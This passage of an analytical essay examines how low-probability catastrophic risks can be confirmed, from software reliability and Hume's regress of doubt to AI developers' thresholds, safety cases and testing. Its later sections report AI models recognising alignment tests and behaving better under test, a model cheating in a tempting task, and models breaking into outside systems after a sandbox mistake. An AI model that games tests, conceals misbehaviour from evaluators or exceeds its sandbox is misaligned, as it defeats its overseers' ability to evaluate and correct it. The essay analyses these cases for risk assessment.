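Experts may find it easier to use Littlewood's idea and give some probability that the system has no faults. A faultless system survives every trial, so each success raises this probability. Even if it starts out very small, a long enough record of successes can bring it as close to certainty as anyone likes, and the bound can then fall below y.

Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable saying that a system is so simple, and its proofs so thorough, that it may be completely correct than saying that a system is too complex to be correct but very probably fails extremely rarely. The usual evidence also fits the first claim better. Good engineering practice consists largely of avoiding, finding and removing faults, so, as Littlewood and Strigini argue, it is evidence that a program is perfect rather than evidence for a particular failure rate.

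Perfection here means only that the software will never fail in a given environment. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, thinks that sufficiently simple software could be perfect, but that we can never be certain it is.

This kind of belief can add a great deal to testing. An assessor who starts from ignorance and sees n hours without failure should put the chance of another 10n hours without failure at only 1 in 11. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, consider an assessor who is 95 percent confident before testing that a system has no critical faults. After the same n hours, this assessor can put the chance at 96 percent or more, even if any faults cause failures at the rate that makes this chance lowest.

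That is a far stronger conclusion, but the test raised the figure only from 95 to 96 percent. The record adds more confidence to predictions over shorter periods. The chance of no failure in the next n/10 hours is at least 99.8 percent.

Bloomfield and Rushby use this to explain how regulators can reasonably approve airliners. A failure that would bring down an aircraft must be unlikely across all the flights that aircraft of its type will ever make, which may total a billion. No test could last that long. But only a few aircraft fly when a new type enters service, and the regulator needs confidence only about the first few months. Those months then provide evidence for the next period, when more aircraft are flying. Rushby adds in *Indefeasible Assurance* that the authorities can ground the fleet and fix the problem if something goes wrong. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity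 when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have since worked out a similar method for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping".

The pandemic agent could copy part of this, for example by allowing a new technique in a few laboratories before the rest. But the first failure might be the catastrophe itself, and stopping the work afterwards would then be too late. The agent also has no equivalent of a faultless program. A physicist can argue that a collider is unable to destroy the Earth, but it is hard to see how anyone could argue that people are unable to release a germ they have altered.

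The possibility that a system is perfect also helps when that system backs up another. At Sizewell B, the primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, but the secondary system was hard-wired and perhaps simple enough to be free of design faults. Either could shut the reactor down. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), Littlewood and Rushby show that the chance of both failing on a demand is at most the chance that the primary fails multiplied by the probability that the secondary is imperfect. If these are one in 1,000 and one in 100, the chance of both failing is at most one in 100,000.

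Multiplying the two systems' chances of failure would be a mistake, because a demand on which one system fails is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. But whether the secondary system contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand comes next. Assessors can therefore multiply the primary's chance of failure by the chance that the secondary contains a fault, and the product won't understate the risk of both failing, even if a faulty secondary always fails when the primary does. This works if the assessors know both numbers. They usually don't, and something that makes them doubt one number, such as a careless contractor, may well make them doubt the other.

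### A second line of argument

Engineers also back up one argument with another. In Littlewood and Wright's model, an expert has two arguments that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The program passed 4,602 tests, and there is a proof that it matches its specification. The tests mislead if the oracle that judges them is wrong, and the proof misleads if the specification is wrong. In one example, each argument alone leaves 12 percent doubt, and the two together leave 4.5 percent. If the doubts were independent, they would multiply to 1.4 percent.

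The difference can be much greater. In another example, the expert thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the specification is wrong. If the oracle would still be right in that case, the two arguments together leave a doubt of about two in 10,000. If the oracle would be wrong too, perhaps because its designers relied on the same specification, the doubt is about 10 percent, some 450 times higher, even though the tests and the proof are the same.

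Adding a second argument can even lower confidence. With one set of beliefs, the expert starts out 80 percent confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6 percent, and successful tests alone would raise it to 99.96 percent, but both together raise it to only 96.7 percent. The expert thought a perfect program very unlikely, and the model assumes that any program will pass a check against a wrong specification. The successful proof therefore suggests that the specification is wrong, which makes the oracle less trustworthy.

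Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in this example seem unrealistic, and they don't say how often real experts would reason this way. But the logic is familiar. Someone whose bathroom scale shows that they have lost ten kilos overnight should suspect the scale.

The argument for never stopping assumes that some further act would always add to the agent's confidence, but gathering evidence may not. If the agent's beliefs are consistent, it can't expect another inspection to raise its confidence on average, because the possible falls must balance the possible rises. Tightening control is different because it can change the risk itself.

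Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, multiply the doubts when two arguments are independent, so doubts of 5 and 10 percent leave 0.5 percent. They then multiply the resulting 99.5 percent confidence by the assessor's confidence that the arguments are independent. If that is 90 percent, the result is about 89.5 percent. This seems too low, because the better argument alone gave 95 percent. If independence fails but both arguments are otherwise as good as before, the assessor can still rely on that 95 percent. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives about 99 percent, so the second argument reduces the doubt from 5 percent to about 1 percent.

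Suppose the pandemic agent has three arguments for its claim of one in 10 million: few people have the necessary skills, sellers of synthetic DNA refuse suspicious orders, and inspectors would notice a secret laboratory. Like the three layers of the LHC's safety case, these could all fail together, for instance if a cheap machine let untrained people make dangerous germs at home. If the agent gives this a one in 1,000 chance, it can satisfy the credence reading only by showing that the yearly risk of a pandemic would be at most about one in 1,100 even in a world with such machines.

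## Does every doubt call for a further doubt?

The pandemic agent's doubts are themselves estimates. It may have misjudged the chance that all three of its arguments fail together, which it puts at one in 1,000, and it may also misjudge how good its judgement is. This is the regress of confidence, in which each judgement of reliability seems to need a further judgement of its own reliability. If every step lowers the agent's confidence a little and the steps never end, does any confidence remain?

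David Hume thought that, by the rules of reason, repeated doubt would leave no confidence at all. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he began with mathematics, where the rules are certain but people make mistakes in applying them. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, give the example of someone who adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. The answer is right, but the person can't be certain of it, and how sure they should be depends on how often they have got such sums right before.

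A person's estimate of their own reliability might also be wrong. Hume wrote that "we are oblig'd by our reason" to add a new doubt about that estimate, then another about the judgement behind the new doubt, and so on. He thought that each doubt must lower the original probability, however slightly, and that endless reductions would bring it to nothing.

Hume didn't expect anyone to give up their beliefs. He could find no error in the argument, but he noticed that people go on believing things anyway, and inferred that belief depends more on habit and feeling than on reasoning. The philosopher David Stove thought less of the argument, and Peijnenburg and Atkinson use his verdict as their title. Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748. *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* (Millican, 2018) offers the explanation that he had probably come to see its faults.

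*Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) discusses two similar worries raised since. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that anyone who allows probabilities of probabilities seems bound to allow an endless hierarchy of them, which he found hard to interpret. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher imagined a claim with a probability of 0.9, where the probability that this figure is right is also 0.9, and so on for ever. He argued in 2010 that we would then know effectively nothing about the original claim, because nothing in the series is ever settled.

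Kaplan and Garrick dealt with doubt about a probability by spreading belief over the possible values of a frequency, which avoids part of the problem. Chance and credence are different, as *Measuring Uncertainty* points out, so having a credence about a chance doesn't commit anyone to having a credence about that credence, and so on. But Hume's doubt was about the person making the judgment. The agent may have spread its belief badly over the possible chances, and the distinction between chance and credence doesn't help it find out whether it has.

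### A sum instead of a product

Many readers think Hume was multiplying probabilities. If each judgement has a 90 percent chance of being sound, provided the next one up is sound, then two levels give 81 percent, ten give 35 percent, and an endless series gives zero. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that such a product need not reach zero. If the doubts shrink fast enough, say from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the product levels off at about 81 percent. But Hume gave no sign that he expected the doubts to shrink, so Peijnenburg and Atkinson think Quine's objection misses the point and that the mistake is to multiply at all.

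A judgement can be sound even if somebody has misjudged how reliable it is. The person adding up the numbers may have overrated their own arithmetic and still got the right answer. Let A be the proposition that the original judgement is sound, and B the proposition that the judgement of its reliability is sound. Then

P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not B) P(not B)

Hume's product contains only the first term. The second has the same form as the term that Ord and colleagues added to safety reports, but here it has the opposite effect, restoring some of the confidence that the doubt removed.

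Peijnenburg and Atkinson suppose that a judgement has a 0.9 probability of being sound if the next one up is sound, and 0.5 if it isn't, and that these numbers are the same at every level. Someone who is certain of B gives A a probability of 0.9. Suppose they now begin to doubt B, but are certain of the judgement above it, C. The probability of B falls to 0.9, so that of A becomes

(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

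Doubting C as well lowers it to 0.844, and the next doubt lowers it to about 0.838. The reductions are 0.04, 0.016 and 0.0064. Each is 40 percent of the one before, so even an endless series of them adds up to less than 0.07.

The final value is easy to find. Let a be the probability that a judgement is sound if the next one up is sound, b the probability that it is sound if the next one up is unsound, and x the value on which the series settles. Adding one more level must leave x unchanged, so

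x = ax + b(1 − x)

which gives

x = b / (1 − a + b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, x is 5/6, or about 83 percent.

The result doesn't depend on where the doubter starts. A doubter who assumes that the topmost judgement is certainly unsound gets 0.5 with one level, 0.7 with two and 0.78 with three, and also ends at 5/6. Further doubting can also raise confidence. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, and the doubter gives the topmost judgement an even chance of being sound, the probability of A rises from 0.55 to 0.575 and eventually to 0.6.

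Distant doubts fade because they affect the original judgement only through all the levels between. In the first example, each level passes on 40 percent of any change in the one above it, so a change ten levels up shrinks to about a ten-thousandth of its size by the time it reaches A. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". They allow for exceptions, in which the links approach certainty so quickly that distant judgements keep their influence. The calculation does not assume that the doubts are independent, so it avoids the trouble that this assumption caused for programs, arguments and reviewers. If one mistake spoils both a judgement and the assessment of its reliability, the calculation accounts for it with a smaller b.

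Savage's endless hierarchy therefore doesn't rule out a definite probability, as Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011) had already argued in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*. Rescher has more of a point, because his series of 0.9s gives *a* but not *b*, and depending on *b* the answer could be anything from zero to 0.9. We need both numbers to know something about the original claim, but we don't need a certainty at the top of the hierarchy.

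If nothing is certain, where do the values of a and b come from? Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that they come from experience, and that anyone who doubts them can start a new series of judgements about each. The chain then becomes a branching network, and they show that the influence of distant doubts still fades in it. This seems right, but it guarantees only that there is an answer, which will be a bad one if someone chooses the nearest values of a and b badly.

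### The cost of endless doubt

The remaining doubt, 1 − x, is what matters for a risk estimate. If the agent's first doubt about its safety argument is one in 1,000, then a is 0.999, and the amount that endless further doubts add to it depends almost entirely on b.

| Chance that a judgement is sound although the next one up is not (b) | Doubt after ten levels | Doubt after endless levels |
|---|---|---|
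| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.65% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.95% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.99% | 50% |
| 0 | 1% | 100% |

In the first row, the whole regress only doubles the doubt, from 0.001 to about 0.002. In general, the total doubt is less than the first doubt divided by b.

The last two rows are closer to what Hume had in mind. When b is zero, the second term is also zero and the product is correct. But someone who gives a sum zero probability of being right is certain that it is wrong, and Hume wanted a loss of all belief. Millican points out that Hume seems to have measured belief on a scale where zero means indifference, which is one half on the modern scale. If A is the proposition that the answer to a yes-or-no question is right, Hume's "nothing" therefore corresponds to the fourth row.

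Two of Millican's examples show the difference between the cases. If someone bets on a series of horse races and wins only if every horse wins, their chance of winning shrinks towards zero as the number of races grows. Someone who hears a report that has passed through a long line of people should come to think it as likely to be false as true. If the report is a plain yes or no, and each person has a one in 1,000 chance of reversing it, the numbers are the same as in the fourth row, because a second reversal restores the original message.

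Is checking a safety argument like either of these? Suppose a reviewer approves an analysis without reading it. The approval is worthless, but it doesn't make the analysis any worse, and if competent people wrote the analysis, it is probably right. So b should usually be well above zero. But b would be low if whatever misled the reviewer had also misled the analysts. For instance, an agency that badly wanted to declare the risk acceptable might misjudge both the risk and its own impartiality.

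To satisfy the credence reading, the agent needed a doubt below one in 10,000 about its argument for secure laboratories. The regress lowers that limit by an amount that depends on b. If b is 0.5, a first doubt of one in 20,000 is low enough to allow for every later doubt as well. If b is only 0.01, the first doubt has to be about one in a million.

Under the confidence reading, the allowance can be even smaller. With b at 0.5, an agent that starts with 97.4 percent confidence will still have 95 percent after an endless series of doubts. The agent that halved its doubt every year and reached 95 percent after three years could cover the whole regress with a fourth year of work.

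When b is very low, doubt grows slowly. Ten levels of doubt cannot raise a first doubt of 0.1 percent above 1 percent, as the middle column of the table shows. With b at 0.001, the doubt would not reach 25 percent until about the 350th level, and it is hard to imagine what a judgement at that level would be about.

### Is anyone obliged to keep asking?

Millican makes this difficulty his main objection. He accepts that we make mistakes and should allow for them, but he denies that reason obliges us to keep raising a further doubt about each doubt.

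Suppose you have solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if your answer is wrong. An offer of insurance gives you a reason to ask how reliable you are. If your records show that you get 95 percent of such equations right, a fair price for the insurance is $50. The natural way to check the 95 percent is to go back to the records and count again. Asking how good you generally are at estimating your own reliability is unlikely to help.

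It could help in the unusual case where you had made many such estimates before and learned afterwards that they were always three percentage points too high. You should then lower this one to 92 percent and pay $80 for the insurance. You would have no reason to change your answer to the equation, because it would still be more than ten times as likely as any other. Two or three levels further up, there are no past cases to consult, so anything you said about your reliability would be speculation.

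The philosopher William Morris, defending Hume, calls it sheer dogmatism to stop at any level of reflection without showing that judgements there can't be wrong. Millican replies that we have to learn from experience whether further reflection improves our judgements. People get worse at reflection as it becomes more abstract, and a chess player who dwells on past blunders during a game may well make new ones. Hume told us to judge our reasoning by its record, and a method that leads us to abandon answers that are right more than 90 percent of the time has a terrible record.

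Thomas Reid had objected on different grounds in the eighteenth century. He argued that checking your reliability and finding it good should strengthen your confidence in the answer, and that Hume hadn't shown why checking must always weaken it. The rising series above, from 0.55 to 0.6, partly supports Reid because it shows that adding levels doesn't have to lower the probability.

Millican's reply works best where there are records, and there are almost none for engineered pandemics. The agent has no record of how well it judged earlier pandemic limits, so it lacks data even for the second level of doubt. That makes a third or fourth level pointless, but it doesn't show that the agent's first doubt is small. If the agent chose one in 1,000 because the number seemed modest, it should look for evidence about laboratories and DNA sellers, which is the equivalent of counting the records again.

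### Errors about errors

Ord and colleagues faced a short version of the regress, since their warning that arguments may be flawed applies to their own paper. They suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example, a reported risk of one in a billion became one in a million. Allowing for their own possible error gives

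(0.9 × 0.000000001) + (0.1 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.0000001

or one in 10 million. This is still a hundred times the reported figure, so even Ord and colleagues' severe doubt about themselves lowers their estimate only tenfold.

An overall credence depends only on the average of the probabilities that go into it, so doubting the 90 percent changes the answer only if the doubt moves that average. If the right figure is equally likely to be 82 or 98 percent, for example, the average is still 90 and the answer stays the same.

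For other quantities, errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose the size of next year's worst outbreak follows a bell curve, and a catastrophe is anything at least five estimated standard deviations above the centre. If the estimate is right, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.29 in a million, well within a limit of one in a million. But suppose the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 10 percent larger or 10 percent smaller than the estimate. If it is larger, the chance is 2.7 in a million, and if it is smaller, practically zero. The average is about 1.4 in a million, which exceeds the limit even though the two possible errors are the same size.

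In *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, Taleb (2012) starts from this effect to argue against cutting off the chain of doubts. An error rate is itself an estimate, so it has an error rate too, and there is no obvious place to stop. In Taleb's main model, each layer of doubt raises or lowers the standard deviation by the same percentage. His figures imply the following chances of the five-standard-deviation catastrophe.

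| Layers of error | Errors of 1 percent | Errors of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 in a million | 0.29 in a million |
| 5 | 0.33 in a million | 42 in a million |
| 10 | 0.38 in a million | 230 in a million |
| 25 | 0.56 in a million | 1,500 in a million |

The effect is much greater for more extreme outcomes. With 25 layers, an outcome ten standard deviations out becomes 3,347 times as likely if the errors are 1 percent, and 3.6 billion billion times as likely if they are 10 percent. (Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, print the same figures but attach them to the wrong error rates.)

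If every layer has the same error rate e, each one multiplies the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 1 + e², so the variance grows without limit as layers accumulate, however small e is. But if the errors shrink, with the first at 20 percent and each later one nine tenths of the one before, the variance ends up only 23 percent higher. Taleb thinks shrinking errors are rare outside simple sampling problems, and suggests assuming that the errors in any forecast don't shrink.

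The explosive model, however, is a doubtful description of errors about errors. If an error rate of 10 percent is itself uncertain by 10 percent, it lies between 9 and 11 percent, and the next layer changes it by only a tenth of a percentage point. Taleb also considers this version and finds its effect very mild. However many layers there are, the standard deviation is then never more than about 11 percent too low, and the chance of the catastrophe never exceeds 1.7 in a million. For the chance to explode, each layer must add a new error in the standard deviation as large as the first.

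Each doubt may lead to another for a while. An agent might allow for errors in its data, then notice that its model of outbreaks could be just as far off, and then the biology behind the model. But these are separate mistakes about the world, each of which the agent can investigate, and there is no reason to expect an endless series of equally large ones. Taleb doesn't object to stopping, so long as people declare where they stopped and admit that they didn't choose that point on statistical grounds. Taleb and Cirillo likewise accept a stopping point based on a long track record. The agent should mainly learn from their work that it is dangerous to leave out the first layer of doubt, since including that layer was enough to move the estimated risk from within the limit to above it.

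### Knowing without knowing that one knows

So far the doubts have been matters of degree. But people who ask whether a limit has been "confirmed" often want to know whether anyone *knows* that it holds. That could lead to a different regress, if knowing something requires being able to know that you know it.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that you can know something without being in a position to know that you know it. If you can judge the height of a distant tree only to within two metres, you can't know by looking that an 11-metre tree is over ten metres tall, because a nine-metre tree would have looked much the same. If the tree is 13 metres tall, you have enough margin for error to know that it is over ten. But to know that you know this, you would have to know that the tree is over 12 metres, and for that it would have to be over 14.

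Risks can work in the same way. Suppose the agent's methods can't distinguish between risks that differ by less than a factor of three. The agent can then know that the yearly risk is below one in a million only if the true risk is below one in 3 million. It can know that it knows this only if the risk is below one in 9 million, and a third level of knowledge requires a risk below one in 27 million. If the true risk is one in 5 million, the agent can know that the limit holds but can't know that it knows. Ten levels would require a risk below about one in 59 billion, and if every level were necessary, the risk would have to be zero.

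The philosopher Kevin Dorst disagrees, defending the principle that anyone who can know something can also know that they can. Suppose an inspector knows that the limit holds but doesn't know that they know it. They must leave open the possibility that they don't know. But because they know that the limit holds, it holds in every possibility they leave open, including that one. They should therefore be entitled to say, "If I don't know that the limit holds, it holds." No regulator would accept such a statement, and Dorst thinks its absurdity counts against Williamson's view.

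The tree example is still hard to explain away. Even if Dorst's principle were true, it would not settle everything, because he allows that a rational person can be unsure how confident their evidence entitles them to be. So on the confidence reading, an agent might be entitled to 95 percent confidence without being certain that it is entitled to it.

Whether the agent can confirm that the limit holds therefore depends on what "confirm" means. If it means knowing that the limit holds, and Williamson is right, the agent may have confirmed the limit without being able to tell that it has. It could get a second level of assurance from better instruments or a lower risk, and a third in the same way, but each level would be harder to reach than the last. A rule that required every level would reject any risk above zero, including risks that the agent knows to be within the limit.

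## Can limits on catastrophic risk from AI be checked?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models rarely set risk limits, so they rarely have to confirm that a risk lies below one. They mostly set capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without help, and a model that crosses it must have stricter safeguards. A risk limit applies to harm in the world, for example the yearly probability of a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage.

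A weaker model used by thousands of criminals may add more risk than a model that can break into networks but is kept locked away by its developer. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore treat capability as only the source of risk. A capability threshold leaves out who the attackers are, whom they attack and how an attack leads to harm. Developers understandably prefer capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before release, whereas the risk depends on what strangers do with the model afterwards.

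Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks comes closer to a risk limit than most. It applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model can, among other things, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) noted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

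### Limits without numbers

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some criteria concerned risk tolerance, which is a limit on the risk a developer will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining this limit, and many policies relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most developers also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown dangers.

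Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The scores measure what companies promise in their policies, so a company could be more careful than its score suggests. But outsiders can't check a limit without knowing what it is. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders can't easily examine it or notice when it loosens. Several developers also measure the risk from their models relative to competitors' models, so their limits rise if every company's models become more dangerous together.

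California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own policy. However, the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, and vaguer policies are harder to violate.

### From a test score to a risk

Murray and colleagues have a six-step method for turning evidence about capability into an estimate of risk. They developed it mainly on cyberattacks.

1. The analysts choose scenarios to represent the whole range of attacks. Each combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method.
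2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through every stage of an attack, and the damage from a success.
3. They estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. They pick indicators of how much a model would help, such as its score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Experts estimate how the quantities would change at a given score.
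6. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them, which produces a spread of possible yearly losses.

Suppose 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year to hold a hospital's files to ransom. A gang has to get into the network, spread through it and lock the files, and its chances of success at these stages are 50, 40 and 10 percent. Then 2 percent of the 1,000 attempts succeed, and at $5 million each the yearly loss is $100 million. If a new model doubles the number of attempts and raises the three chances to 60, 60 and 20 percent, the loss rises sevenfold to $720 million, although no single quantity has more than doubled. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the experts' figures for all six quantities are 50 percent too high, the estimated loss is about 11 times the true loss.

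The result is a claim with a stated level of confidence. In Murray and colleagues' example, analysts might be 90 percent confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above a certain level. The researchers acknowledge that high confidence in an overall claim is hard to reach, but think their method makes it possible. The simulation carries the experts' stated uncertainty through to the answer, but it can't account for a missing scenario or for experts whose ranges are all too narrow. Doubt about the argument itself therefore has to be added to the remaining 10 percent.

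Murray and colleagues also say there is too little data on harm from AI to test such models properly. Cyberattacks at least happen often, so if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, analysts will know they have to revise it.

### Where the numbers run out

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used this approach to look for common minimum thresholds that an outside auditor could check. For each type of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtracted the harm that would have happened without AI, and adjusted the total for how widely the developer releases the model.

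The best-supported input to Anterola and colleagues' model is the yearly damage from cybercrime worldwide without AI, which they estimate at about $500 billion, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Nobody could detect an extra $1 billion a year, spread over many small attacks, against a total that uncertain. Checking total damage could therefore show that a prediction of a tenfold rise was wrong, but it couldn't reveal much smaller errors. The model's other inputs, including the chances of success and the effect of restricting access, are illustrative values that Anterola and colleagues chose themselves and hope to see replaced by better evidence.

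For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold and could use the calculation only to identify which evidence was missing. Murray and colleagues had pointed out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But fifty years without an engineered pandemic gives only a loose bound, and nearly all of those years came before AI models could help anyone make a pathogen. So the method gives no number for the danger most similar to that of the pandemic agent.

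For a third danger, AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues proposed a threshold that depends on whether AI progress has become faster than its earlier trend. They didn't try to estimate harm.

### Seven parts of a safety case

A developer could instead write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and say how confident it is in the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, tries this on a fragment of an argument that a model cannot make cyberattacks worse. The fragment has seven parts, all of which must hold. If the parts are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each, so 95 percent overall requires about 99.3 percent in each part, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Adding up the doubt in each part gives almost the same answer.

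Barrett and colleagues expect that such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially where a part depends on a forecast. A complete safety case would have many more parts, and with 70, each would need about 99.93 percent confidence to give 95 percent overall. Even 95 percent is far less than the credence reading may require. If the developer can say nothing about how large the risk would be if the argument failed, an overall limit of one in a million allows each of the seven parts a doubt of no more than about one in 7 million.

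They suggest that other structures might do better, such as giving several different arguments for the same claim or putting a probability in the claim itself. The second change seems necessary in any case. They examined the claim that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and 95 percent confidence in that means little until somebody says how much risk is unacceptable.

Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts to estimate probabilities for individual parts. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, which is an advantage over asking a few specialists in private. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong. If the panellists are all copies of one model, they will probably share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who think independently.

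### Systems that recognise a test

Failure-free tests can show that a risk is small only if they are a fair sample of real use. AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 usually considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

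Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 real uses but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, it will fail only one test in 10,000, so the testers need about 46,000 tests instead of 4,602. If it recognises every test, no number of tests is enough. Testers who start by giving a 1 percent probability to having such a model will still give it at least 1 percent after a million passed tests, because a harmless model would have passed them too. This possibility alone means they must put the probability of misbehaviour in the next real use at one in 100,000 or more.

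It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

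A test can overstate a risk as well as miss it. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that hides its behaviour would do so most effectively when it correctly infers the test's purpose.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026), tests Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In a task that tempts models to cheat, it cheated 34 percent of the time. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative. The result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added line hints at the purpose of the test as well as revealing that it is a test.

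Anthropic looks for the same problem inside its models. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it linked signs that the model recognized a test to a real choice the model made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But another LessWrong writer, cheema (2026), points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody outside the company can correct the results.

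### Evidence that expires

A test record applies to only one version of a system. Unlike an airliner type, which may fly for decades, an AI model may have a successor before anyone has finished studying it. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Developers therefore apply earlier evidence to new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which reports the model's tests, rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, citing an assessment from the month before. For biological weapons, it argues that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. This kind of argument is reasonable, but the earlier assessment warns that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they do, similar results in past tests will be a poor guide to risk.

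Evidence about a model's risk can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Stelling and colleagues mention that people may build better tools around it or find new ways to attack with it. Outside checks can also lapse. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

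One response is to release a model in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company first gave to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* goes further and recommends live monitoring and repeated authorisation, on the grounds that testing before release is necessary but not enough. Under such a system, no confirmation that a risk is below a limit would be final.

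### What "low" means

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), described high-stakes risks from misalignment as low. The main argument for this is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which dates from August and covers earlier models. The report makes eight main claims, several of them graded in words. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely".

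Four weaker judgements support that claim, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". The reasons given include experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. But the four judgements may share a flaw, since the report concedes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That would weaken both the latest test results and the experience with earlier models, which also depends partly on tests.

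Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1 percent chance. The report also considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from such a model. Suppose that means 60 percent. If the model would otherwise cause a catastrophe, the remaining risk is 0.4 percent. For the risk to be one in a million, "very unlikely" would have to mean one in 400,000, and few people use the phrase for anything so rare.

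The August report also raised the rating for the risk of catastrophe from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says the rating rose because recent incidents had made the company less certain. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected them to the real internet. In four cases they broke into outside systems. Anthropic later searched its records and found no other case as serious.

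The rating therefore behaves like an overall credence. It can rise because people have become less sure, even if no model has become more dangerous. Anthropic deserves credit for changing the rating in response to evidence. But it had already summarised alignment risk as low when it released Mythos 5 in June, so someone who followed only the headline word would have missed the change. Without a numerical tolerance, nobody can say whether moving from very low to low took the risk past a limit.

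### Will the disagreements end in time?

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist at Resolution and previously held the same post at the UK AI Security Institute. His estimate is imprecise and reflects his view that several of the most basic disputes about AI are unsettled. He expects them to remain so until it is too late to change course, so people will have to act without knowing who was right. He thinks they should pause AI development now.

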